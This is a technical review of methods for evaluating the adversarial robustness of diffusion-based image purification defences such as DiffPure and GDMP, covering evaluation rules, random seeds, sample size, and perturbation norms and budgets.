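| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

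They dismiss worst-of-N differences of this size as random variation and conclude that DiffHammer has no advantage. That seems premature for DiffPure, where DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images under worst-of-10. It had almost no advantage under majority vote, but one would expect that pattern from an attack that concentrates on some of the runs. However, the worst-of-N advantage did not appear on GDMP, and a single trial on each defence is not enough to settle the question.

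### Does the first success count?

Du and colleagues object to counting an attack as successful as soon as one run gives the wrong label, since that may be luck. So they save the adversarial images and judge them in a separate stage, with new random draws. This stage is also quick. For their energy-based purifier, judging a saved image took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for a standard test that included the attack.

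*DiffAttack* addresses the same problem from the attacker's side. It treats each answer as a coin toss with an unknown bias. One error does not show that the system often gets an image wrong, so the attack keeps raising the loss after the system makes a mistake. This should produce more reliable adversarial examples, but the tester still has to measure how often they work.

Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack against DiffPure on their own 510 images and evaluated the saved attack images. Robust accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with scores averaged over 50 draws. DiffAttack's original figure was 46.88%, but that test used a different sample, so luck may explain only part of the gap between it and the 55.49%. Comparing one draw with 50 is cleaner because both used the same saved images, and it suggests that many of the errors in the single run came from images that the system usually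 labels correctly.

DiffHammer only partly avoids this problem. At each step, it uses new random draws both to judge the image from the previous step and to compute the next gradient. Wang and colleagues say that this leaks no information, because each image is tested with noise that the attack has not yet used. That is true of each check by itself, but the algorithm returns the lowest robustness from any step, and the lowest of many noisy results tends to be too low. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the image with one set of draws and judging it with another.

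Counting the first success is legitimate if the threat model lets the attacker submit every intermediate image to the real system. The report should then give the total number of submissions, which could be 1,000 even if the rule's name suggests only ten.

### Why more draws can raise or lower robust accuracy

In Du and colleagues' own PGD attacks on DiffPure, going from one draw to 50 lowered robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% under an ℓ∞ budget, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 budget. The same process can cause both changes, because with enough draws the system almost always gives the more common answer. An image that is misclassified on less than half of single draws becomes reliably correct, and one that is misclassified on more than half becomes reliably wrong.

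Let image i have error rate pᵢ, and let n be the number of images. Going from one draw to a very large vote changes the expected robust accuracy by

(1/n) · [ Σ pᵢ over images with pᵢ < ½ − Σ (1 − pᵢ) over images with pᵢ > ½ ]

if there are only two possible labels. The first sum counts the occasional errors that voting removes, and the second counts the occasional correct answers that it removes. Take two imaginary attacks on 100 images:

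| Attack | Error rates | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 images at 5%, 60 at 90% | 44% | 40% |
| Weak | 80 images at 15%, 20 at 90% | 70% | 80% |

Under the strong attack, the defence misclassifies most images in more than half of its runs, so a majority vote discards more correct answers than wrong ones. The vote has the opposite effect under the weak attack, where the defence still classifies most images correctly in more than half of its runs. Averaging the scores has much the same effect as voting, except where a few runs give extreme scores.

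The results of Du and colleagues follow this pattern:

| Defence | Attack | One draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth energy-based purifier | PGD, ℓ∞ | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| DDPM purifier | PGD, ℓ∞ | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| DiffPure | PGD, ℓ∞ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DDPM purifier | PGD, ℓ2 | 64.71% | 68.23% |
| DiffPure | PGD, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| DiffPure | BPDA, ℓ∞ | 80.39% | 86.08% |

The norm itself probably does not explain the difference. BPDA also used an ℓ∞ budget, but it was a weak attack, and extra draws raised the accuracy.

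The number of draws can also exaggerate the difference between two attacks. With one draw, DiffPure's accuracy was 37 points higher under BPDA than under PGD; with 50 draws on the same images, it was 44 points higher.

### Clean accuracy needs the same rule

A random purifier also makes mistakes on unaltered images, and worst-of-N counts every one of them. Wang and colleagues report clean accuracy under both the average and worst-of-N. The attacked figures here are for PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

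| Defence | Images | Average over draws | Worst-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Unaltered | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| DiffPure | Attacked | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| GDMP | Unaltered | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| GDMP | Attacked | 72.32% | 50.00% |

The attack reduced DiffPure's average accuracy by 21 points and its worst-of-N accuracy by 36. Comparing average accuracy on clean images with worst-of-N accuracy on attacked images would give a loss of 50 points, but 14 of those come from repeated runs on unaltered images.

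The clean results also show that DiffPure's mistakes are concentrated on certain images. If every unaltered image had the same 9% error rate, only about 39% would be classified correctly in all ten draws, but nearly twice as many were.

In DiffBreak, Kassis and colleagues always compare clean accuracy from a single draw with worst-of-N accuracy under attack, however many draws the attack uses. DiffPure's fall from 89.06% to 17.19% therefore combines the effect of the attack with the effect of repeated runs. If its clean accuracy over ten draws was close to the 76.56% that Wang and colleagues measured, at least 12 of the 72 points came from the repeated runs alone. The share may be larger, since the attack could check each image up to 1,000 times. A proper control would submit the unaltered images as many times as the attacked ones.

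They measured clean accuracy with a single draw because an honest user submits an image once, while an attacker may retry. That is a reasonable way to describe a service, but it does not measure how much damage the perturbation did, so a report should give clean accuracy both for a single draw and for the number of draws used under attack. Their majority-vote results don't have this problem, because each clean figure used the same number of draws as the attacked result beside it. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 91.02% with ten draws and 92.19% with 128.

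Using the same rule for clean and robust accuracy also changes the result for the saved DiffAttack examples. With 50 draws instead of one, DiffPure's accuracy on them rose by 6 points, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 89.00% to 93.33%. The attack therefore reduced accuracy by 33.5 points with one draw and 31.8 points with 50, a much smaller difference than the robust accuracies alone suggest. For the PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget, Du and colleagues' figures imply that the drop grew from 45.3 to 51.6 points, although robust accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

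## How far do random seeds and the choice of images move the result?

Two teams can run the same attack on the same random purifier, judge it by the same rule, and still report figures several points apart. Chance enters a robustness test in four places:

| Source of chance | What varies | What a fixed seed does |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | PGD's random start, SPSA's directions, Square's patches | Repeats the same choices |
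| The defence during the attack | The noise behind each gradient or query | Repeats the same noise |
| The defence at judgement | The noise when the tester submits the finished image | Repeats the same answer |
| The test images | Which images the tester uses | Repeats the same sample, if the program picks it at random |

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Fixing the seed lets other researchers reproduce a result, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. If one seed feeds the whole program, an extra attack step changes every random number drawn after it, so two attacks may be judged under different noise even when both use seed 0. Giving each of the four sources of randomness its own seed avoids this.

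### Three trials on the same 60 images

Du and colleagues ran three trials of PGD against DiffPure on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, with full gradients and an ℓ∞ budget. They judged the results with 1, 30 and 50 evaluation draws:

| Trial | 1 draw | 30 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% |
| 2 | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |
| 3 | 58.33% | 60.00% | 58.33% |
| Standard deviation | 5.36 points | 2.55 points | 1.67 points |

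With one draw, the highest and lowest trials were 10 points apart, or six images. With 50 draws they were two images apart.

Three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation well. Even if the extra draws had no effect, a fall as large as the one from 5.36 to 1.67 would happen by chance about 9% of the time, assuming the two sets of trials are independent. The direction of the result is not in doubt, though, because averaging over more draws must reduce the evaluation noise. It is less clear whether each trial repeated the attack or only the evaluation. If the attack was new each time, some of the remaining spread comes from the attack's random choices, which extra evaluation draws cannot remove.

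When results vary this much, selective reporting can inflate them considerably. If a developer ran ten trials with a standard deviation of 5.36 points and published only the best, the figure would be about 8 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 1.67 points, it would be less than 3 points too high.

The choice of images seems to have mattered even more. With 50 draws, DiffPure averaged 56.67% on these 60 images across three trials that agreed closely, but it scored only 41.76% on the 510 images in the main PGD test. Sampling alone would rarely produce a 15-point gap, so something else may have differed too. The table of trials lists the classifier as WRN-20-10, while the other tests used WRN-28-10, but "20" is probably a misprint.

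### How much the sample of images matters

If a tester picks n images at random and judges each one once, the standard error of the measured robust accuracy R is

SE = √( R(1 − R) / n ).

For the 60 images, with R = 0.544, this is √(0.544 × 0.456 / 60) = 0.064, or 6.4 points. About 95% of random samples give a result within two standard errors of what the same test would give on an unlimited supply of similar images. The next table applies the formula to several tests:

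| Test | Images | Robust accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, repeated trials, one draw | 60 | 54.44% | 6.4 points |
| Du and colleagues, DiffPure on ImageNet | 100 | 24.00% | 4.3 points |
| Kassis and colleagues, ten-step AutoAttack | 256 | 48.05% | 3.1 points |
| Lee and Kim, DiffPure, surrogate gradients | 512 | 46.84% | 2.2 points |
| Croce and Hein, Carmon and colleagues' network | 10,000 | 59.53% | 0.5 points |

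Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. Attacking a purifier on 500 images can already take days, which is why precise figures are common for ordinary classifiers but rare for purifiers.

When two results come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack and 43.53% under Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 3.3-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. We can't tell from these two figures alone which attack was stronger.

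### What repeated runs leave out

Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports a result of 46.84 ± 1.44%. The 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on one fixed subset of 512 images. It is smaller than the binomial standard error of 2.2 points because it doesn't include variation from the choice of images.

Let qᵢ be the chance that the defence labels image i correctly after an attack, counting all the randomness in the attack and the judgement. If R is the average of qᵢ over all the images the tester could have picked, then

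R(1 − R) = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + variance of qᵢ between images.

The first term on the right comes from random variation between runs on a given image, and the second comes from some images being easier to break than others. Repeating the attack on the same images measures only the first term.

Repeating a test on the same images can miss the variation that comes from the choice of images, as the previous section's two imaginary defences show. Defence A has an independent 30% chance of mislabelling each attacked image in each run, while B always mislabels the same 30% of images. With 100 fixed images and one random draw per image, A's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, while B's stays the same. If the tester picks 100 new images at random for each run, the standard deviation is 4.6 points for both.

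For Lee and Kim's test, subtracting the squares gives √(2.2² − 1.44²), or about 1.7 points from the choice of images. Averaging five runs reduces the other part from 1.44 to 0.64 points, so the standard error of their average is about 1.8 points. A thousand more runs on the same images would not bring it below 1.7. (The 1.44 comes from only five runs, so these figures are rough.)

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

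Using a fixed set of images helps the tester compare two attacks or two defences. An image that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, gives no evidence about which attack is stronger. Let n be the number of images tested, b the number that only the first attack breaks, and c the number that only the second breaks. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

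In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues compared the DiffHammer attack with ordinary gradient averaging on DiffPure. Under a majority vote of ten, accuracy was 38.28% and 39.45%, a gap of 1.17 points, or 3 images in 256. If the two attacks had used separate samples, the gap would have had a standard error of 4.3 points. On the same images, it depends on how many images the attacks disagreed about. The table shows three possibilities, with the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally strong attacks:

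| Only DiffHammer breaks | Only the ordinary attack breaks | Standard error | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 images | 0 images | 0.7 points | 25% |
| 13 images | 10 images | 1.9 points | 68% |
| 43 images | 40 images | 3.6 points | 83% |

A gap of three images is therefore no evidence of a difference, regardless of how many images both attacks broke. If one attack had broken six images that the other missed, and the other had broken none that the first missed, a split that uneven would have had only a 3% chance of occurring if the attacks were equally strong. A paired comparison can thus detect a gap of 2.3 points in favourable cases, while separate samples of 256 images would need a gap of more than 8 points.

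Pairing also helps with the larger gap that Kassis and colleagues attribute to random variation. Under worst-of-ten, 44 images survived the ordinary attack and 26 survived DiffHammer. The evidence for a real difference would be weakest if no image survived both attacks, and even then luck alone would produce such an uneven split about 4% of the time. If half of the 26 had also survived the ordinary attack, the figure would be 1%. On the guided purifier GDMP, DiffHammer did worse than the ordinary attack. Under majority vote, 43 images survived the ordinary attack and 65 survived DiffHammer, a gap about as unlikely to arise by luck. DiffHammer may really be stronger in one case and weaker in the other, but a 4% result is not conclusive when there are four comparisons to choose from. A list of which images survived each attack would give a much clearer answer.

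### When the attacker knows the noise

Fixing the random seed is convenient in laboratory tests, but it changes the threat model for a deployed defence. The usual white-box attacker cannot predict the defence's noise, whereas one who learns the seed can reproduce every random value and attack the defence as a deterministic system.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu and colleagues measured what this knowledge is worth. They used a DiffPure-style purifier with DDPM, which adds noise in both the forward and the reverse process. The test used 20 PGD steps, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images:

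| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward only | 45.41% |
| Reverse only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

When the attacker knew only the forward noise, the result changed by 19 images, which could be chance. Most of the robustness disappeared only when the attacker knew all the randomness in the defence. The second purifier, which used the deterministic DDIM, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise.

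The 30-point gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the value of secrecy, because the attack in the first row was fairly weak. When the attack used 200 steps and 20 draws instead of 20 steps and 10 draws, the same purifier kept 41.02% accuracy, which reduces the gap to 24 points.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, made a similar comparison. They used PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and BPDA on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255:

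| Noise at judgement | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, no averaging in the attack | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Unknown, attack averages over draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Known to the attacker | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| From a different seed than the one attacked | 77.4% | 66.3% |

In the last row, an attack tailored to one seed did less damage under another seed than an attack that assumed no particular seed. On ImageNet, the tailored attack barely lowered accuracy from its clean level of about 68%. A leaked seed is therefore of little use to an attacker once the defender changes it.

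The purifier's own noise explains this. When Liu and Wei kept the input fixed and varied the noise, the purified images spread over an ℓ2 radius of 3.28. When they fixed the noise and varied the input within a radius of about 1, the outputs stayed within a radius of 0.24. The purifier therefore still shrinks a typical small change to about a quarter of its size when the noise is known, which gives some protection. Liu and Wei used this shrinkage and the size of change needed to fool the bare classifier to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0% on CIFAR-10. The prediction did not depend on attack gradients, and it is close to the measured 23.7%.

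### Is the rest of the robustness real?

Liu and Wei call the accuracy under known noise "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. Some of the rest certainly comes from weak attacks. Liu and Wei's 59.3% for unknown noise is far above the 41.02% that Liu and colleagues measured on a similar purifier using more computation.

But I don't think masking can be the whole explanation, because the two attackers face different problems. Let ξ stand for all the random numbers in one run of the defence, and let "correct" be 1 if the system gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Then

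average over ξ of [ min over δ of correct ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over ξ of correct ].

On the left, the attacker sees the noise first and chooses a change δ to suit it. On the right, the attacker must choose one change without being able to predict the noise. In the previous section's example, brightening a pixel fooled half of the purifier's runs and darkening it fooled the other half. An attacker who knows which kind of run is coming always succeeds, so accuracy is 0%, while one who doesn't know can succeed only half the time, even with perfect gradients and unlimited computation. The 50-point difference is real protection against a single attempt, but an attacker who can retry will soon succeed.

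Liu and colleagues tested whether a real purifier behaves this way. They gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and used the average gradient to attack all of them together. The loss rose much less than when the attacker aimed at one known set, and they concluded that no single direction works against all the noise. The experiment supports this only weakly, because they took just one gradient step per image and scaled the result up. A longer attack might have found a change that worked against many more of the 128 sets.

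The right figure depends on how the defence gets its noise. If it draws new, unpredictable values after the image arrives, the attacker cannot know them, and the known-noise figure is too pessimistic for a single attempt. If a service restarts its generator from the same published seed each morning, the known-noise figure applies.

### PurSAMERE: a purifier with a fixed seed

A developer can avoid the problem by building a purifier with no secret noise. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches near the incoming image for an image that its score network can denoise well. At each of 232 noise levels, it adds four noise patterns to the current image and measures the network's error in predicting them. It then moves the image to reduce this error. To avoid narrow dips in the error caused by flaws in the network, it takes the gradient at a nearby image where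 the error is slightly higher. The seeds for the noise patterns are fixed, and the attacker knows them.

The system therefore gives the same image the same label every time, and the attack needs no averaging over draws. Hoang and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10 for 20 attack steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The search radius is the farthest the purifier may move the image in ℓ2 distance:

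| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

With 200 steps on a subset of 1,000 images, robust accuracy at the largest radius was 67.9%.

All of these white-box attacks used BPDA with the identity function rather than full gradients. Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because the purifier clips its output and runs an optimisation, which makes it hard to differentiate. But clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere, and Du and colleagues took full gradients through a purifier with 1,500 steps. Its accuracy was nearly 44 points lower under that attack than under BPDA.

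The rise from 48.17% to 69.08% is also hard to interpret. A wider search may remove more of the attack, but it may also make the identity function a worse substitute for the purifier, because the substitute is good only if the purifier's output changes in roughly the same way as its input. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so at a radius of 3 the purifier can move the image considerably farther than the attacker can.

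Hoang and colleagues say a deterministic white-box test gives a "reliable lower bound" on accuracy. The inequality above gives a lower bound for a random defence only if the attack finds the worst change for each set of noise. BPDA does not guarantee this, so 69.08% remains an upper estimate.

The comparison with earlier purifiers is uneven too. In a table labelled as a BPDA test, Hoang and colleagues list their 69.08% beside known-noise results from Liu and colleagues, including the 16.80%. But Liu and colleagues describe their attack as PGD. If that attack took gradients through the purifier, the earlier purifiers faced a much stronger attack than PurSAMERE did.

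### Keeping the best of several attack seeds

PurSAMERE is deterministic, so an adversarial example that fools it once will fool it again. A tester may therefore attack each image with many seeds and count the image as broken if any attempt succeeds.

When a defence is random, the attack seed that looks best may only have been lucky during scoring. Suppose ten seeds produce ten versions of an image, each with a 30% chance of fooling the system in each run. The tester runs each version ten times and keeps the one that fools the system most often. On average, that version will have fooled the system 5.3 times in its ten runs, and 38% of the time it will have done so at least six times, enough to make the majority result wrong. In ten fresh runs, the same version fools the system three times on average, and six or more times only 4.7% of the time.

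Testers can still use many attack seeds if they evaluate the chosen version on fresh draws. More seeds then strengthen the attack only if they produce images that fool the system more often.

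## How do the norm and the perturbation budget change the verdict?

Every robust accuracy is measured against one set of allowed changes to the image. The two usual sets for CIFAR-10 are an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A defence can look weak under one and strong under the other. Good results under both do not show that it can handle blurred or slightly warped images.

### Two overlapping budgets

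Changing all 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over all the values alters each by only 2.3/255, but an ℓ2 attacker can also put the whole change into one value, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robust accuracy under one budget doesn't bound robust accuracy under the other.

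Which budget is more useful to an attacker depends on how many values affect the loss. For a linear loss with gradient g, the largest possible increase is (8/255) · ‖g‖₁ under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.5 · ‖g‖₂ under the ℓ2 budget, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of g's entries. If k values matter equally and the rest not at all, the comparison is:

| Values that matter, k | Increase under ℓ∞, divided by increase under ℓ2 |
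|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.31 |
| 254 | 1.0 |
| 3,072 | 3.5 |

Most classifiers probably respond to far more than 254 values, so the ℓ∞ budget is usually the harder test.

Kassis and colleagues concentrate on ℓ∞ attacks because these have repeatedly done more damage to purifiers than ℓ2 attacks. This holds at the usual budgets but not at every budget. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would allow every change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows and many others, so a perfect attack would do at least as much damage with it. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the usual budgets have no rigorous justification in the literature and seem to have been chosen purely empirically.

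### PGD results under the two norms

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim ran PGD and AutoAttack on the same types of defence under both budgets. The table gives the lower of the two results in each case, which was PGD's for the purifiers and AutoAttack's for the adversarially trained networks:

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
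| ADP | 33.48% | 73.32% | 39.8 points |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 79.45% | 32.6 points |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82% | 83.59% | 27.8 points |
| Best network adversarially trained for that norm | 63.38% | 78.80% | 15.4 points |

DiffPure is almost 17 points behind the best adversarially trained network under ℓ∞ but level with the best one under ℓ2, where Lee and Kim's own purifier is ahead. Lee and Kim nevertheless concluded that purifiers do worse than adversarial training, apparently because they used PGD results for both kinds of defence. The best ℓ2-trained networks kept about 85% accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack lowered their accuracy further.

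I wouldn't conclude that purification wins under ℓ2 either. DiffPure's 79.45% comes from a test with surrogate gradients, and Du and colleagues later measured 70.00% in an ℓ2 test with full gradients and one evaluation draw.

DiffPure's two figures may also come from two differently configured systems. Nie and colleagues used a noise setting of t* = 0.1 for their main ℓ∞ tests and 0.075 for ℓ2. Lee and Kim report two different clean accuracies, 90.07% and 91.41%, which suggests that they did the same. A deployed purifier needs a single setting, chosen without knowing which attack it will face.

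### Why Gaussian noise suits small ℓ2 changes

Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so how well it hides a change δ depends only on the ratio of ‖δ‖₂ to the noise's standard deviation σ. Someone who knows both the original and the altered image, and sees one noisy copy, can guess which image it came from with probability Φ(‖δ‖₂ / 2σ) at best. With ADP's noise (σ = 0.25), this is 84% for an ℓ2 change of 0.5 and over 99.9% for the full ℓ∞ change.

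The purifier and classifier see only the noisy picture, so they can't react strongly to a change that the noise hides. If one run labels the original image correctly with probability p, then after the change it does so with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

For p = 99%, no ℓ2 change of 0.5 can reduce the probability of the correct label below 63%, so most runs would still return that label. The formula guarantees almost nothing against the full ℓ∞ change, though that doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. Randomised smoothing relies on the same reasoning. Kassis and colleagues note that its guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and require thousands of runs per image.

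Noise cannot explain the whole difference between the norms, because the adversarially trained networks also did 15 points better under ℓ2. But the purifiers gained at least about twice as much, as one would expect if the noise helps them particularly with short changes.

Nie and colleagues found that the best amount of noise depends on the attack. Their text gives the best t* as 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, but their main settings use 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. They also conclude that the ℓ2 attack disturbs the image least and so needs the least noise, which suggests that the text has the two values swapped.

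### Why results on different datasets are not comparable

On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Each value may move only half as far as on CIFAR-10, but a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the full change has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The classifier also has a thousand labels to confuse instead of ten. Lee and Kim tested DiffPure with PGD on three datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarially trained network |
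|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.38% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 97.85% | 34.30% | 60.90% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.48% | 38.71% | 39.11% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy is 8 points lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but it keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on ImageNet (54% against 52%). Neither comparison is very informative, because the ImageNet attack ran for 20 steps and the others ran for 200.

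Robust accuracies on different datasets aren't comparable, even under the same perturbation budget. SVHN images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and DiffPure classifies clean SVHN images more accurately, yet its robust accuracy on SVHN is 12 points lower. Readers can still compare how defences rank within one dataset under equally strong attacks.

### Curves over several budgets

A tester can avoid relying on one budget by plotting robust accuracy against ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls this plot the robustness–perturbation curve and argues that it should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

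Two curves can cross. Suppose two defences each label five clean images correctly, and the smallest successful changes, in units of 1/255, are:

| Defence | Smallest successful changes | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 9, 10, 11 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 7, 12 | 100% | 20% |

A paper that tested only at 4/255 would recommend B, and one that tested only at 8/255 would recommend A. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point about real networks, calling conclusions drawn from a single ε misleading.

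Some attacks, such as FAB, search for the smallest successful change to each image. Sorting the images by the size of that change gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget from one run. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search on each image. Finding the smallest successful budget between 0 and 16/255, to the nearest 1/255, takes four attacks. If the defence uses a random purifier, one unrepresentative output can send the search in the wrong direction, so each step needs evaluating over several random draws.

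*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtered transformations of the image, includes a published example. The attack was PGD on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% |
| 20/255 | 58.62% |

Raising the ℓ∞ budget tenfold lowered accuracy by only 17.5 points, and raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 3.0 lowered it by only 7.4. The result at 8/255 alone would not have shown this slow decline, which may mean that the defence is very robust or that the attack is weak. The attacker did not know about the defence, and *DRIFT* presents the figures as an upper bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which also checks the attack itself, but this curve ends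 with accuracy still far above zero.

### Spatial transformations

Developers often promote purification as protection against attacks that nobody anticipated in training. Nie and colleagues tested this claim for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, one noise setting and three attacks. StAdv, the spatial attack, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The ℓ2 budget was 1.0, twice the usual one:

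| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Best of three methods designed for unseen attacks | 40.0% | 34.9% | 49.6% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The low figures for adversarial training are convincing, because an attack that succeeds needs no further proof.

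DiffPure's high figures are much less reliable. Nie and colleagues evaluated it with adjoint gradients, and Lee and Kim found that this method overestimated DiffPure's ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 27 points. An error a quarter of that size under StAdv would remove DiffPure's 5.4-point lead over the methods designed for unseen attacks. Nie and colleagues also concede that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

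### Frequency-based attacks

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, each with a strength and a position. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested attacks that alter the waves' strengths, their positions, the pixels or all three. The attacks had no fixed budget, only a penalty that grew with the ℓ2 distance from the original. These are the ImageNet results for the combined attack:

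| Classifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.04% | 70.08% | 64.26% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.07% | 75.94% | 74.67% |
| Swin-B | 0.00% | 78.81% | 77.25% |

After purification, the classifier was nearly as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones. But as Amerehi and Healy describe the test, they made the adversarial images for the classifier alone and purified them afterwards, so the attack didn't take the purifier into account. Transfer tests of this kind had also made the high-level guided denoiser look robust. The results show that a diffusion model can remove frequency changes made without regard to it, but not that it is robust to frequency attacks.

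### Blur, patches and distortion

PGD adds a number to each pixel value, but a real change to a picture may not be naturally additive. Suppose a sharp vertical edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. The picture looks the same to a person, but 32 pixels have gone from black to white. That is an ℓ∞ change of 1 and an ℓ2 change of √96, or about 9.8, nearly twenty times the usual ℓ2 budget. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 cannot mask a change of that length.

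Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, give a similar explanation for why ordinary purifiers struggle with such changes. A purifier that treats the change as additive has to search so far from the input that plausible images of several classes come within reach, and it may settle on the wrong one. Their own purifier estimates the clean image and the transformation together. They tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images against an adversarial blur, a 7 × 7 patch in the centre, a smooth distortion and the usual additive attack:

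| Defence | Additive, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Blur | Patch | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 9.57% | 10.74% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training on that type | 35.35% | 20.11% | 76.37% | 14.25% |
| DiffPure | 79.10% | 59.38% | 69.73% | 23.06% |
| NAPPure, type known | 82.81% | 66.40% | 76.75% | 48.24% |
| NAPPure, type unknown | 76.56% | 60.54% | 76.37% | 25.39% |

DiffPure's accuracy is 56 points lower under the distortion than under the additive attack. Its 79.10% under the additive attack is far above the roughly 45% found in stronger tests, so the attack on purifiers was probably weak, although this version of DiffPure also used a newer diffusion model. If a weak attack was enough to lower DiffPure's accuracy that far under the distortion, the result is stronger evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable. It also means that NAPPure's higher results are less convincing evidence of robustness.

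Much of NAPPure's advantage also depends on knowing the type of change in advance. Without that knowledge, it beat DiffPure on distortions by just over 2 points, or 12 images.

### Low-frequency changes and perceptual limits

Kassis and colleagues reasoned that typical attacks change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and that a purifier's noise easily masks such changes. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, so the change varies smoothly across the picture. They set a limit of 0.05 on LPIPS instead of using a norm budget. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares a trained network's internal responses to the original and altered images.

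Under majority vote, the more forgiving of the two rules tested, DiffPure with 128 votes and WideResNet-70-16 kept 47.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the ℓ∞ attack, but 3.13% (8 of 256 images) against the low-frequency attack. No other combination of purifier (DiffPure or GDMP) and classifier did better against the low-frequency attack, and on ImageNet none classified more than one image in 256 correctly. Adding an adversarially trained classifier to DiffPure did not help, leaving 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

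Wesego and Rooshenas similarly found that a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model had 0.0% accuracy under the attack. Their own purifier, TARO, did substantially better, but they attacked only 64 images per trial, and TARO contains the kind of optimisation loop that can make an attack fail even when the defence is not robust.

The two attacks had different sets of allowed changes, so the fall from 47.72% to 3.13% doesn't measure how much stronger the low-frequency attack is. No formula converts an LPIPS distance of 0.05 into an ε. A smooth change can be large in both norms and still have a small LPIPS distance, while the ℓ∞ budget allows fine patterns that LPIPS might penalise.

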